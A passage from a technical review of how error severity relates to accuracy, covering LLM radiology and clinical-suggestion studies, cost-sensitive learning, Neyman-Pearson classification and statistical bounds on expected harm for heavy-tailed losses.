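| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| A radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| The explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

Moving from standard to agentic retrieval raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3% of questions. High-risk errors that a model consistently repeated when asked again rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. This is an exception to the idea that higher accuracy means fewer severe errors, but the evidence for it is weak. With 200 questions, the overall rise in high-risk errors is 1.4 questions per model, and a second radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. Errors that met a stricter definition, choosing an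 option that directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation, fell from 1.9% to 1.6%.

Better evidence lowered both the overall error rate and the high-risk error rate in all 34 models. The radiologist's explanation cut errors from 26.5% to 5.9% and high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The share of errors that were high-risk barely changed, from about 45% to 44%, so the models became safer almost entirely by making fewer errors. The radiologist knew the right answers when writing the explanations, so these results are an upper limit on what good evidence can do, and a hospital could not use the same method in practice.

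Wind and colleagues point out that one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third. But the drop in accuracy, from 94.1% to 92.5%, is a 27% increase in errors, which accounts for most of the increase in high-risk errors.

High-risk errors also clustered on a few questions. When the models saw only the question, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors, and on each of the 15, more than half of the models made one. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, 33 of them with a high-risk answer. The rate of high-risk errors therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. If questions like these 15 were twice as common, that rate would rise from 12% to about 17%.

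Clustered errors also limit how much a second opinion can help. In votes among three models, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions when they saw only the question, and the votes did no better on average than the best single model in the group. Wu and colleagues had more success when models revised each other's written advice, especially when the models came from different companies, provided that a strong model went last.

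### Fatal suggestions

Errors and severity of harm have a negative covariance when a model errs less often on cases where an error would do more harm. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found this pattern in an experiment with 61 published hospital cases. They gave language models the notes of a fictional doctor who had missed the diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps. Clinicians had graded how much harm each step could do, up to death. On average, the 21 model versions repeated 58.4% of the mildly harmful suggestions, 54.6% of the moderate ones, 41.0% of the severe ones and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones. In 14 of the 21, the rate fell with each increase in severity.

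Models that repeated fewer suggestions overall seem to have avoided the potentially fatal ones even more, so they also made milder errors. OpenAI's older GPT-4o repeated 89.8% of the mild suggestions and 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones. At their high reasoning settings, its successor GPT-5 repeated 59.3% and 25.9%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39.0% and 11.1%. Three models are a small sample, and even Gemini 3 Pro repeated enough potentially fatal suggestions to be dangerous to follow blindly.

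Lopez and colleagues then ran every case 20 times and kept only the suggestions that a model repeated in more than half of the runs. This cut the mild ones by 63% and the potentially fatal ones by 83.5%, to 5.3%. Wind and colleagues tried a similar majority vote on the radiology questions, but it changed the rate of high-risk errors by less than a percentage point. A majority vote removes only errors that vary from run to run, and on these questions the models gave their high-risk answers almost as consistently as their right ones.

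### Random and systematic errors

In all these comparisons, the error rate and the kind of error change together. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated them experimentally in *The Critic Can Hurt*, which studies programs that search for the best way to build a predictive model from a table of data. In each round, the program tries one of 96 configurations and keeps the best so far. A language model acting as a critic reads the results and names the configuration to try next.

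To test different kinds of error, the researchers took a policy that chooses well and replaced each of its choices with a bad one at a set probability. When the replacements were random untried configurations, the search lost almost nothing, even at high error rates. When they were the worst remaining configuration, or the worst one similar to the current best, the losses accumulated. The search always keeps its best result, so a random error wastes at most one round and may even find a good configuration, whereas systematically bad choices waste many rounds in a row.

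A simple calculation makes the point. Suppose a share g of the advice is good and worth v random tries, a share b is systematically bad and worth nothing, and the rest is random and worth one try. An average round is then worth gv + (1 − g − b) tries. This exceeds 1, the value of a round without a critic, only if

g(v − 1) > b.

Random errors do not appear in this condition. Du and colleagues derive it for an idealized search and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a critic to help.

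A small language model with eight billion parameters, used as the critic, made the search do worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. In the worst case, the final score dropped from 0.93 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A perfect critic could have raised the score by less than 0.01. With 250 configurations and 20 rounds instead of 96 and eight, the same critic did no harm on that dataset, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra configurations from that of the extra rounds.

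More capable critics mostly did less damage, but larger critics did not always do less than smaller ones. A critic with 14 billion parameters stayed within 0.012 of random search on all six datasets tested, while one with 70 billion fell below random search on five of them, by up to 0.031.

### How far does accuracy predict severity?

The severe-error rate cannot exceed the error rate. If a new system's error rate is lower than the old system's severe-error rate, severe errors must have become rarer, even if they make up a larger share of all errors. The radiologist's explanations meet this condition, since their error rate of 5.9% is below the earlier severe-error rate of 12.0%.

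Smaller improvements in the error rate come with no such guarantee. Severe errors become more common whenever the share of errors that are severe grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. From standard to agentic retrieval, the error rate shrank by a factor of 1.10 while the severe share grew by a factor of 1.18, so severe errors became more common.

Across all six radiology conditions, the correlation between accuracy and the high-risk error rate is −0.99, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between the two conditions with a radiologist's explanation and the other four. Among those four, accuracy varies by less than five percentage points and the correlation is −0.64, which means little with only four conditions. Large gains in accuracy have usually brought fewer severe errors per case, in both photograph classification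 and radiology, but a gain of a percentage point or two is poor evidence that severe errors have become less frequent.

This pattern concerns severe errors that are common enough to be counted. A set of 200 questions may well contain none of the rarest and most harmful cases, as with the patients in the triage example.

Accuracy is a much weaker guide to the share of errors that are severe. That share fell as accuracy rose across Peychev and colleagues' 962 models, but in radiology it stayed between 40% and 47%, with no clear trend, while the error rate fell by more than three quarters. Greater accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to expect a system's remaining errors to be milder.

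## What changes when some errors cost more than others?

Developers can't rely on accuracy to make errors milder, but they can design a classifier to account for the severity of its errors. Cost-sensitive learning assigns each error a number for its harm and minimizes the average. Neyman-Pearson classification limits the rate of the more serious error, then minimizes the rate of the other within that limit. Guaranteeing a bound on expected harm can take millions of test cases. Guaranteeing a limit on one error rate takes far fewer, but it only bounds how often that error occurs, not how much harm it does.

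### The cost matrix

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, a table with the cost of each possible decision under each possible truth. For a classifier that flags urgent patients, it looks like this:

| | Patient is urgent | Patient can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | cost(false alarm) |
| Don't flag | cost(miss) | 0 |

Let p be the probability that a patient is urgent, given everything the classifier knows about them. Flagging the patient costs (1 − p) × cost(false alarm) on average, and not flagging costs p × cost(miss). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

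p > cost(false alarm) / (cost(false alarm) + cost(miss)).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the classifier should flag a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/2, the threshold that standard learning methods use implicitly. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the best classifier flags many patients who are almost certainly healthy.

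Because decisions depend only on how the costs compare, a mistake in the matrix can go unnoticed. Elkan's example is a well-known dataset of loan applicants. Its matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should cost the same. The matrix counts the profit lost by refusing a good customer but not the profit earned by accepting one. Correcting it means subtracting 1 from both entries for good customers, which leaves the bank's decisions unchanged but changes the totals. A bank that lends to four customers who all repay is 8 units better off than a bank with one applicant in each of the four outcomes, but under the published matrix the difference is 6. A bound on expected harm concerns the total, so the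 mistake would affect it too.

A threshold of 0.001 also requires accurate estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose a patient is urgent with probability 0.5% and the model's estimate is 0.05%. This error wouldn't change the decision at a threshold of 1/2, but at 0.001 it leaves the patient unflagged, with an average loss of 5 units compared with about 1 for a flag. Such small probabilities are also hard to learn from data. If 1,000 similar patients are each urgent with probability 0.2%, there is a 14% chance that none of them is urgent. A model that copied the observed frequency would then never flag anyone like them.

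For decision trees, which sort cases into groups through a series of questions, Elkan recommends smoothing. If k of the n training cases in a group are urgent, Laplace smoothing estimates the probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2) instead of k/n, so the estimate is never zero. But a group with no urgent patients gets an estimate above 0.001 until it has about 1,000 members, so in smaller groups the smoothing formula determines the decision rather than the data. Naive Bayes, a method that treats a case's features as independent within each class, tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, though it usually ranks cases in the right order. For such models, Elkan advises finding a good threshold by experiment.

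Many developers instead keep the threshold at 1/2 and change the mix of training data. If missing an urgent patient is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, then under Elkan's formula they would keep only one in 1,000 of the non-urgent patients. Elkan proves the formula correct but argues that changing the mix has little effect on what decision trees and Bayesian methods learn. He therefore recommends training on the data as they are and setting the threshold afterward.

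### Costs that vary by case

One matrix is not enough when two misses can differ in cost. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses the bank x dollars, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The same comparison of averages as before shows that the bank should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds

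(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

This threshold is about 40% for a payment of $10, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000.

*Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2011) covers the general problem, where the cost may be uncertain even when the features of the case are known. One example is a charity that pays $0.32 for each letter asking for a donation. It should write to everyone whose expected donation is above $0.32. That includes a person with a 1% chance of giving $50, but not a person with a 20% chance of giving $1. A model that predicts only who will give isn't enough to apply this rule, because the charity also needs to predict how much they will give.

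Scott also proves that training on a cost-weighted version of a standard loss leads to a low expected cost. With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, a classifier's expected cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by no more than its weighted hinge loss exceeds the lowest possible weighted hinge loss. For other common losses, such as the logistic, the proof requires that costs among similar cases not be too heavy-tailed.

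In 2003, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe showed how to make any learning method sensitive to such costs without changing the method. They draw the training cases with probability proportional to cost, which works because of the identity

expected harm = E[C] × (error rate on the cost-weighted distribution).

The cost-weighted distribution multiplies the probability of each case by its cost C and divides by E[C], so that the probabilities still add up to one. A classifier that makes few errors on this distribution therefore does little harm on the original one. To sample from the weighted distribution, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe keep each case with probability C/C_max. In the triage example, this keeps every patient for whom an error costs 10,000 units, 1% of those for whom it costs 100, and 0.01% of those for whom it costs 1. Of a million patients, about 1,190 remain, 84% of them from the rarest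 group. Because so few remain, Zadrozny, Langford and Abe draw several samples, train a classifier on each and combine the results.

### How many test cases does a bound on expected harm take?

Suppose the cost of a decision always lies between 0 and some maximum B. For n independent test cases and a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that the true expected cost exceeds the measured average by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²/B²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives

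n = B² ln(1/δ) / (2t²).

For t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a maximum cost of B = 1 requires about 150 test cases, and B = 1,000 requires about 150 million, because the number of cases needed is proportional to B². With B = 1,000, 150 cases would estimate the expected cost to within 100 units, which is useless if the expected cost is a small fraction of one unit.

Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it has to cover every possible distribution of costs up to B, even one in which half of all decisions cost B. When severe errors are rare, the costs vary much less than that, and Bernstein's inequality takes advantage of this. If σ² is the variance of the cost, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average exceeds the measured one by at most

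√(2σ² ln(1/δ) / n) + B ln(1/δ) / (3n).

Suppose a classifier makes an error causing 1,000 units of harm in one of every 100,000 cases, and an error causing 1 unit in 1% of cases. The variance of the harm per case is then about 10, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of up to 250,000. With σ² = 10, about 21,000 test cases are enough for t = 0.1.

Nobody knows the variance in advance, though, and a sample without severe errors makes it look tiny. A version of the inequality that uses the measured variance has larger constants to allow for this, and requires roughly 87,000 cases if the sample contains no severe error. Without outside knowledge of the variance, that number can't fall much further, because a severe-error rate of 0.01% would alone cause 0.1 units of harm, and ruling it out takes about 30,000 cases without a severe error. A variance-based bound can thus make the required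 number of cases grow in proportion to the maximum cost B instead of B².

A tester who can deliberately sample more of the cases where errors do the most harm needs far fewer cases. By the identity above, an error bound of 1% on the cost-weighted distribution limits the triage classifier's expected harm to 1% of 11.89, or 0.119 units per patient. Establishing that bound takes 300 cases without an error, drawn in proportion to the harm an error would do, and about 252 of them would come from the rarest group. The same assurance took 250,000 cases when patients were chosen at random. The hospital would have to know how common each group is and how much harm an error does there. It would also need old records, since it takes about 250,000 admissions to find 252 patients from the rarest group.

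All these calculations assume a finite maximum cost, and losses without one need other methods.

### A limit on the more serious error

Neyman-Pearson classification is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In their theory of hypothesis tests, a researcher caps the probability of one kind of error and then makes the other as unlikely as possible. In triage, the miss rate is the share of urgent patients whom the classifier doesn't flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-urgent patients whom it does. Neyman-Pearson classification aims to minimize the false-alarm rate while keeping the miss rate at or below a limit α with confidence 1 − δ.

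The overall error rate is an average of these two rates, weighted by how common each class is, so errors on a rare class hardly affect it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. Of 6,365 observations, only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. A model that never predicted one would miss all 60 but be wrong less than 1% of the time.

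In a toy example, dangerous and safe cases are equally common. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and average 0 for dangerous cases and 2 for safe ones. A classifier makes the fewest errors if it calls a case safe whenever the score is above 1, but it then misses 16% of the dangerous cases. Raising the threshold to 1.65 lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-alarm rate from 16% to 36%.

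In practice, developers don't know these distributions and have to choose the threshold from data. They might pick the threshold that brings the measured miss rate down to α. When Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets, about half of the resulting classifiers had a true miss rate above α, because a measured rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. Huang (2026) shows in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* that the problem is worse when developers also use the same data to fit the classifier's weights. Fitting picks up chance patterns in the data, so the true miss rate is above α even on average. Huang estimates this bias by refitting the classifier on random halves of the data, then adjusts the threshold to correct for it.

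The method that Tong and colleagues propose works with any classifier that scores cases. If higher scores mean that a patient looks safer, the steps are:

1. Split the urgent patients in the data into two random halves. Train the scoring rule on one half and the non-urgent patients.
2. Score the n urgent patients in the other half, and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k from 1 to n, compute v(k), the sum of (n choose j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) over all j from k to n.
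4. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and use the kth score as the threshold. The classifier flags every patient who doesn't score above it.

To prove this, let s be the score that a fraction α of all urgent patients exceed. The miss rate is above α only if the threshold is below s. In that case, at least k of the n held-out patients scored below s. Each held-out patient scores below s independently with probability 1 − α, so the probability that at least k do is v(k). The proof doesn't assume the scores are good, so the limit on misses holds even for a poor scoring rule, though such a rule leads to more false alarms.

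With 100 held-out patients and α = δ = 0.05, the method chooses k = 99. Only one of the 100 then scores above the threshold, so the measured miss rate is 1%. With 1,000 held-out patients, the measured rate can be 3.8%. The measured rate has to be below α to give the required confidence, but the gap shrinks as the data grow.

There is also a minimum sample. Even the highest score is a valid threshold only if v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ, so the method needs at least

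n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

held-out cases from the severe class. At α = δ = 0.05 this is 59 cases, and at α = 0.001 with the same δ it is 2,995. These are the numbers for a test without errors, applied to one class. With 30 mass killings to hold out, the Early Warning data cannot support a limit below about 7%, even at 90% confidence. A hospital that wanted 2,995 patients from the rarest triage group would have to search through about three million admissions, and it would need as many patients again for training.

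Unlike a bound on the overall error rate, the limit applies only to urgent patients, so it remains valid if they become more or less common, as long as the urgent patients themselves don't change.

### Two tests on a childhood cancer

In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015), Zhao, Feng and colleagues tested such a limit on data from patients with neuroblastoma, a cancer that mostly affects young children. The classifiers used the activity of 10,707 genes to separate 56 high-risk patients from 190 low-risk ones. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, a Neyman-Pearson classifier with α = 5% missed 3.8% of the high-risk patients on average, while three standard methods missed between 31% and 60%. But it wrongly classified 76% of the low-risk patients as high-risk, compared with 10% to 57% for the standard methods.

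Given the mix of patients in the test sets, the Neyman-Pearson classifier was wrong about 63% of the time and naive Bayes about 18%. Compared with naive Bayes, the Neyman-Pearson classifier, with its limit on misses, raised about ten extra false alarms for each miss it avoided, so it did less harm only if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Tong and colleagues applied their method to a larger dataset, with 498 samples and 43,827 gene measurements. They set both α and δ to 10% and compared each limited classifier with a standard version trained to make the fewest errors. The last column of this table follows from the other figures and the sizes of the two classes.

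| Learning method | Miss rate, standard | Miss rate, with limit | False-alarm rate, standard | False-alarm rate, with limit | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.4% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 6.5% | 1.0 |
| Random forest | 12.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 1.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 10.6% | 1.9% | 14.4% | 76.3% | 13 |

The limited versions had a measured miss rate of at most 10% in 89% to 96% of the splits, while the standard versions did so in only 34% to 58%. Tong and colleagues also tried setting the threshold by the miss rate on the training data. For random forests, which fit the training data much better than new data, this led to a miss rate of 53%.

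### Prices or limits?

Defenders of limits object that cost-sensitive learning needs numbers that people may be unable or unwilling to give. Huang notes that it is hard to assign precise costs to some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain. Zhao and colleagues ask whether it is morally acceptable to assign costs at all. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) write in *Imbalanced classification* that assigning costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and that in most applications even experts cannot easily supply them.

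A limit still involves a trade-off, however. In the toy example with a 5% limit, a case at the threshold is about 3.6 times as likely to be safe as dangerous. By flagging cases up to that point, the classifier accepts up to 3.6 false alarms to avoid one miss, as it would if a miss cost 3.6 times as much as a false alarm. A 1% limit would imply a ratio of about 14. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) uses this connection to compute classifiers. In many cases, the best classifier under a set of rate limits is also the best under some set of costs, and one of the paper's algorithms searches for those costs.

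The implied tradeoff between misses and false alarms depends on how hard the problem is, which the person choosing α may not know. In the table above, the same 10% limit added one false alarm per avoided miss with logistic regression and 13 with naive Bayes. A limit can even be too lax. Suppose the average scores in the toy example were 0 and 4 instead of 0 and 2. The classifier with the fewest errors would then miss only 2.3% of the dangerous cases. A Neyman-Pearson classifier with a 5% limit would miss the full 5%, because that lowers the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 0.9%. That would weight a miss only a quarter as heavily as a false alarm, which surely no one setting a limit on misses intends.

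A plausible range for how much worse one kind of error is than the other can be enough to choose between classifiers. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) matches common measures of performance to the decision problems they imply and discusses decision curve analysis, which plots a classifier's net benefit over a restricted range of thresholds. Each threshold corresponds to a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error. For example, someone who thinks that missing a high-risk patient is between two and ten times as bad as a false alarm can prefer the limited versions of logistic regression and random forest to the standard ones, and reject the limited version of naive Bayes.

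The moral objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any exact value placed on a miss, but it does little to support limits, since a limit also implies a value. The stronger case for limits is practical. An inspector can check one with a few dozen severe cases, and the people involved don't have to agree on what a miss is worth. They should still work out the value the limit implies and ask whether they can accept it.

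A limit on one error rate also leaves the other unbounded. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) shows this with the COMPAS data, which are used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. With one error rate limited to 25%, the method of Tong and colleagues mostly kept that rate below the limit, but the other rate was well above 25%. When the two classes overlap too much, no classifier that decides every case can keep both error rates low.

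Rava and Gang therefore let the classifier leave cases undecided. It has two thresholds and decides only when the score is below the lower one or above the upper one. With confidence 1 − δ, both error rates then stay within their limits among the cases it decides. A person can assess the undecided cases, but the guarantee doesn't cover what happens to them, and in triage the wait for that assessment could itself do harm.

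### Severity within a class

A limit on the miss rate is an error bound for one class, and it counts every miss in that class as one. Suppose the hospital counts the two higher-harm groups in the triage example, which make up 1% of patients, as urgent. With a miss rate of 5%, the classifier misses 0.05% of all patients. If an error costs 100 units for every one of them, the misses cause 0.05 units of harm per patient. If they all belong to the rarest group, where an error costs 10,000, the misses cause 5 units per patient. The limit permits both outcomes. The worst case follows from the same formula as before, applied within the class:

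largest harm from misses = P(urgent) × α × CVaR_α(C | urgent).

Tong and colleagues suggest separate limits for classes of different severity, such as more and less dangerous subtypes of a cancer. A 5% limit for each of the two urgent groups lowers the worst case in the triage example from 5 units to about 0.55. But each limit requires its own 59 held-out cases, and finding 59 patients from the rarest group takes about 59,000 admissions. It may also be impossible to meet several limits at once. Tian and Feng's algorithms can detect this when there is enough data, though they keep each error rate only approximately within its limit.

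Finer classes help because severity varies less within each one. If every class has a known maximum cost, the earlier bound ε × C_max can be applied to each class separately. The overall bound is then the sum, over all classes, of each class's error-rate limit times its frequency times its maximum cost.

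## Can expected harm be bounded when a loss has no ceiling?

The bounds on expected harm given so far assume that someone knows the largest harm an error could do, or at least how the harms are distributed. For some hazards nobody knows either, and no amount of test data is enough to find out.

Suppose a classifier's loss is M in a fraction 1/n of cases and 0 in the rest, so its expected harm is M/n. If a tester draws n cases, the chance that all of them show a loss of 0 is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for any large n. The tester then has the same data as if the classifier never did any harm, and must report the same bound, U. But M can be any number, and if it is above nU, the bound is false. A procedure that reports a finite bound after a test with no losses therefore fails at least about 37% of the time for some M, so its confidence is at most about 63%.

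Even 63% is too high a limit on the confidence. If the large loss occurs in only one of every 100n cases, about 99% of samples don't include it, and the same reasoning limits the confidence to 1%.

The statisticians Bahadur and Savage proved a general theorem of this kind in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states it for quantities with no floor or ceiling. Harm has a floor at zero, but the two worlds show that a floor does not help to bound expected harm from above. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists assumptions that do help for non-negative data: a known range, a known stand-in for the variance, or a condition on the moments or the tail.

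### What a moment assumption adds

Let L be the loss on a case. Suppose the tester knows that E[L^(1+λ)] is at most m, for some λ above 0 and no greater than 1. With λ = 1, this is a limit on the average squared loss. In the harmful world E[L^(1+λ)] is M^(1+λ)/n, so M can be no larger than (mn)^(1/(1+λ)). The expected harm M/n that a harmless sample can conceal is then at most

m^(1/(1+λ)) × n^(−λ/(1+λ)).

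The tester has to know the number m. Knowing only that the moment is finite isn't enough, because every moment is finite in both worlds, whatever M is. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) draws the same conclusion from Bahadur and Savage's theorem. A limit on the average loss alone (λ = 0) wouldn't be enough either, because the exponent of n would be zero and more data would not reduce the harm that could go undetected in a sample.

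For a classifier that passes its test without an error, two earlier results combine into a full guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n, and the Hölder bound turns this into

expected harm ≤ m^(1/(1+λ)) × (ln(1/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where m is now a limit on E[C^(1+λ)]. Such a limit covers every classifier, since the loss on a case is never more than its cost. In the triage example E[C²] is about 100,000. A hospital that knows only this figure needs about 21 million cases without an error to show that expected harm is at most 0.119 units per patient. Knowing that no error costs more than 10,000 units brings this down to the 250,000 found earlier.

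### The heavy-tail rate

The factor n^(−λ/(1+λ)) fixes how much data it takes to reduce the uncertainty.

| λ | Uncertainty shrinks like | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1 million times |

A Pareto distribution has finite moments only of orders below its tail index. For the 80/20 pattern that index is about 1.16, so the moment of order 1 + λ is finite only if λ is below 0.16. Halving the uncertainty in an estimate of expected harm then takes more than 150 times as much data.

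A better estimation method would not avoid this. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) proves that for any method, any sample size n and any δ below 1/2, there is a distribution on which the estimate misses the true mean by at least m^(1/(1+λ)) × (ln(1/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)) with probability at least δ. This is the same expression as in the guarantee above, except that m is now the average of the (1 + λ)th power of the distance from the mean.

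### Building an average from exceedance probabilities

Most tests turn up some losses, and developers usually choose a classifier with the help of the data. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, cover both complications. Take a set of candidate classifiers and a power p above 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set satisfies

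expected loss ≤ measured average loss + 2Λ × (E[L^p])^(1/p) × √((d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

The true average loss exceeds the measured average by at most a multiple of the loss's size, as given by its pth moment. The multiple shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number d measures how varied the candidate classifiers are. It is the VC dimension of all events of the form "this classifier's loss exceeds t", and it equals 1 for a single classifier fixed in advance. Λ depends only on p. It is about 1.19 at p = 4 and grows without limit as p approaches 2. For one classifier, 10,000 cases, p = 4 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 9% of (E[L⁴])^(1/4).

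The proof starts from a way of writing an average:

E[L] = ∫ P(L > t) dt, taken from 0 to infinity.

In the triage example, every patient's cost exceeds the levels from 0 up to 1, which contributes 1 to the average. One percent of patients have costs above the levels from 1 to 100, which contributes 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, and 0.1% have costs above the levels from 100 to 10,000, which contributes 0.001 × 9,900 = 9.9. The sum is 11.89, the average cost found earlier.

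Whether a loss exceeds a given level is a yes-or-no matter, so theorems about error rates apply to it. Cortes and colleagues use one that holds for all levels and all candidates at once:

P(L > t) ≤ measured share above t + η √P(L > t),

where η is twice the square root in the bound. The allowance η√P(L > t) gets smaller as exceeding t gets rarer. Adding up over all levels, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most η times the integral of √P(L > t). This integral could be infinite, and the moment assumption rules that out. By Markov's inequality P(L > t) is at most E[L^p]/t^p, so its square root falls at least as fast as t^(−p/2), which has a finite integral at high levels when p is above 2.

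For powers p between 1 and 2, the proof replaces the square root with a pth root. Above a certain high level, it uses only the moment, not the measured shares. Vapnik published one-sided bounds of this type in 1998, but Cortes and colleagues judged his proofs incorrect or incomplete and supplied new ones.

The bound uses the true moment, which nobody observes. The paper's reverse bound uses the measured moment, but it limits only how far the measured average can lie above the true one. This helps little with safety, because the dangerous mistake is to measure too little harm. Cortes, Mohri and Suresh (2020) later proved generally tighter bounds in *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds*, under the same assumption of a finite moment.

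### A bound that needs only one side

The sample average has a poor reputation for heavy-tailed data. If only the variance σ² is known, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees, with failure probability δ, that the average of n samples is within σ/√(δn) of the true mean. This margin is about 4.5σ/√n at 95% confidence, but 1,000σ/√n at a failure probability of one in a million. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) describes this dependence on δ as exponentially worse than for light tails. Statisticians therefore often use other estimates, such as the median of means, which splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages.

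With harm, much of this trouble does not matter. One huge loss in the sample pushes the measured average far above the true one, which makes a bound too cautious but not false. The bound fails only if the measured average is too low, and no single case can pull it down far, since no loss is below zero. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove guarantees that exploit this asymmetry. For one classifier fixed in advance, they recover a result that Aminian had proved shortly before. If the cases are independent, no loss is negative and E[L^(1+λ)] is at most m, then with probability at least 1 − δ

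expected loss ≤ measured average loss + m^(1/(1+λ)) × ((1+λ)/λ × ln(1/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

The variance may be infinite. The added term is at most 1.45 times the bound for a test without errors, so allowing for some errors adds little to the bound beyond the measured losses. With λ = 1 and a failure probability of one in a million, the added term is about 5.3√(m/n).

The proof rests on an elementary inequality. For u ≥ 0 and p between 1 and 2, e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^p/p. Setting p = 1 + λ and u = βL for some β > 0, then averaging, gives

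E[e^(−βL)] ≤ 1 − βE[L] + β^p m/p.

A very large loss adds almost nothing to the left side, so the argument still works when the variance is infinite. A standard argument then shows that the measured average falls short of the true one by t or more with probability at most exp(−n(βt − β^p m/p)), and choosing the β that minimizes this expression gives the bound.

If the developer picks the classifier from a set after seeing the data, Eshima and colleagues add twice the set's Rademacher complexity. This complexity measures how well the candidates' losses can match random plus and minus signs. The limit m must also hold for every candidate. They point out that the moment assumption alone doesn't make this extra term small, or even finite.

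All these guarantees apply to a sample size chosen in advance. A tester who checks the results after every case and stops once they look good enough can be misled. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* constructs intervals that remain valid at all sample sizes at once. In simulations with heavy-tailed data and 800 draws per run, these intervals stayed within their 5% failure rate, while an interval designed for a single sample size exceeded it early on. When the variance is infinite, their width still shrinks at the heavy-tail rate, up to logarithmic factors, but the tester must again know a bound on a moment.

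### PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomized classifier. The developer chooses a probability distribution over classifiers after seeing the data, and a classifier drawn from it handles each case. The bound weakens as this distribution moves away from one fixed beforehand, as measured by the relative entropy (KL) between them.

The original bounds require losses between 0 and 1. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) surveys what later versions assume instead. Some require tails so light that the lognormal distribution is excluded, although all its moments are finite. Others assume a bounded second moment. The paper's own bound assumes that the loss L satisfies E[L^p] ≤ m for every classifier, with p above 1. The uncertainty then shrinks with sample size n like n^(−(p−1)/p), which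 is the heavy-tail rate for p up to 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows.

Some bounds for "unbounded" losses still contain a ceiling. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) assumes that each classifier has a finite maximum loss, though no single maximum has to cover all of them. It also assumes a smooth loss, such as the cross-entropy that developers commonly minimize in training. Under these assumptions, the guarantee applies to one ordinary classifier instead of a randomized one. The result is more suitable for analyzing training than for analyzing hazards, where even a fixed classifier may have no known maximum loss.

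### Clipping the loss

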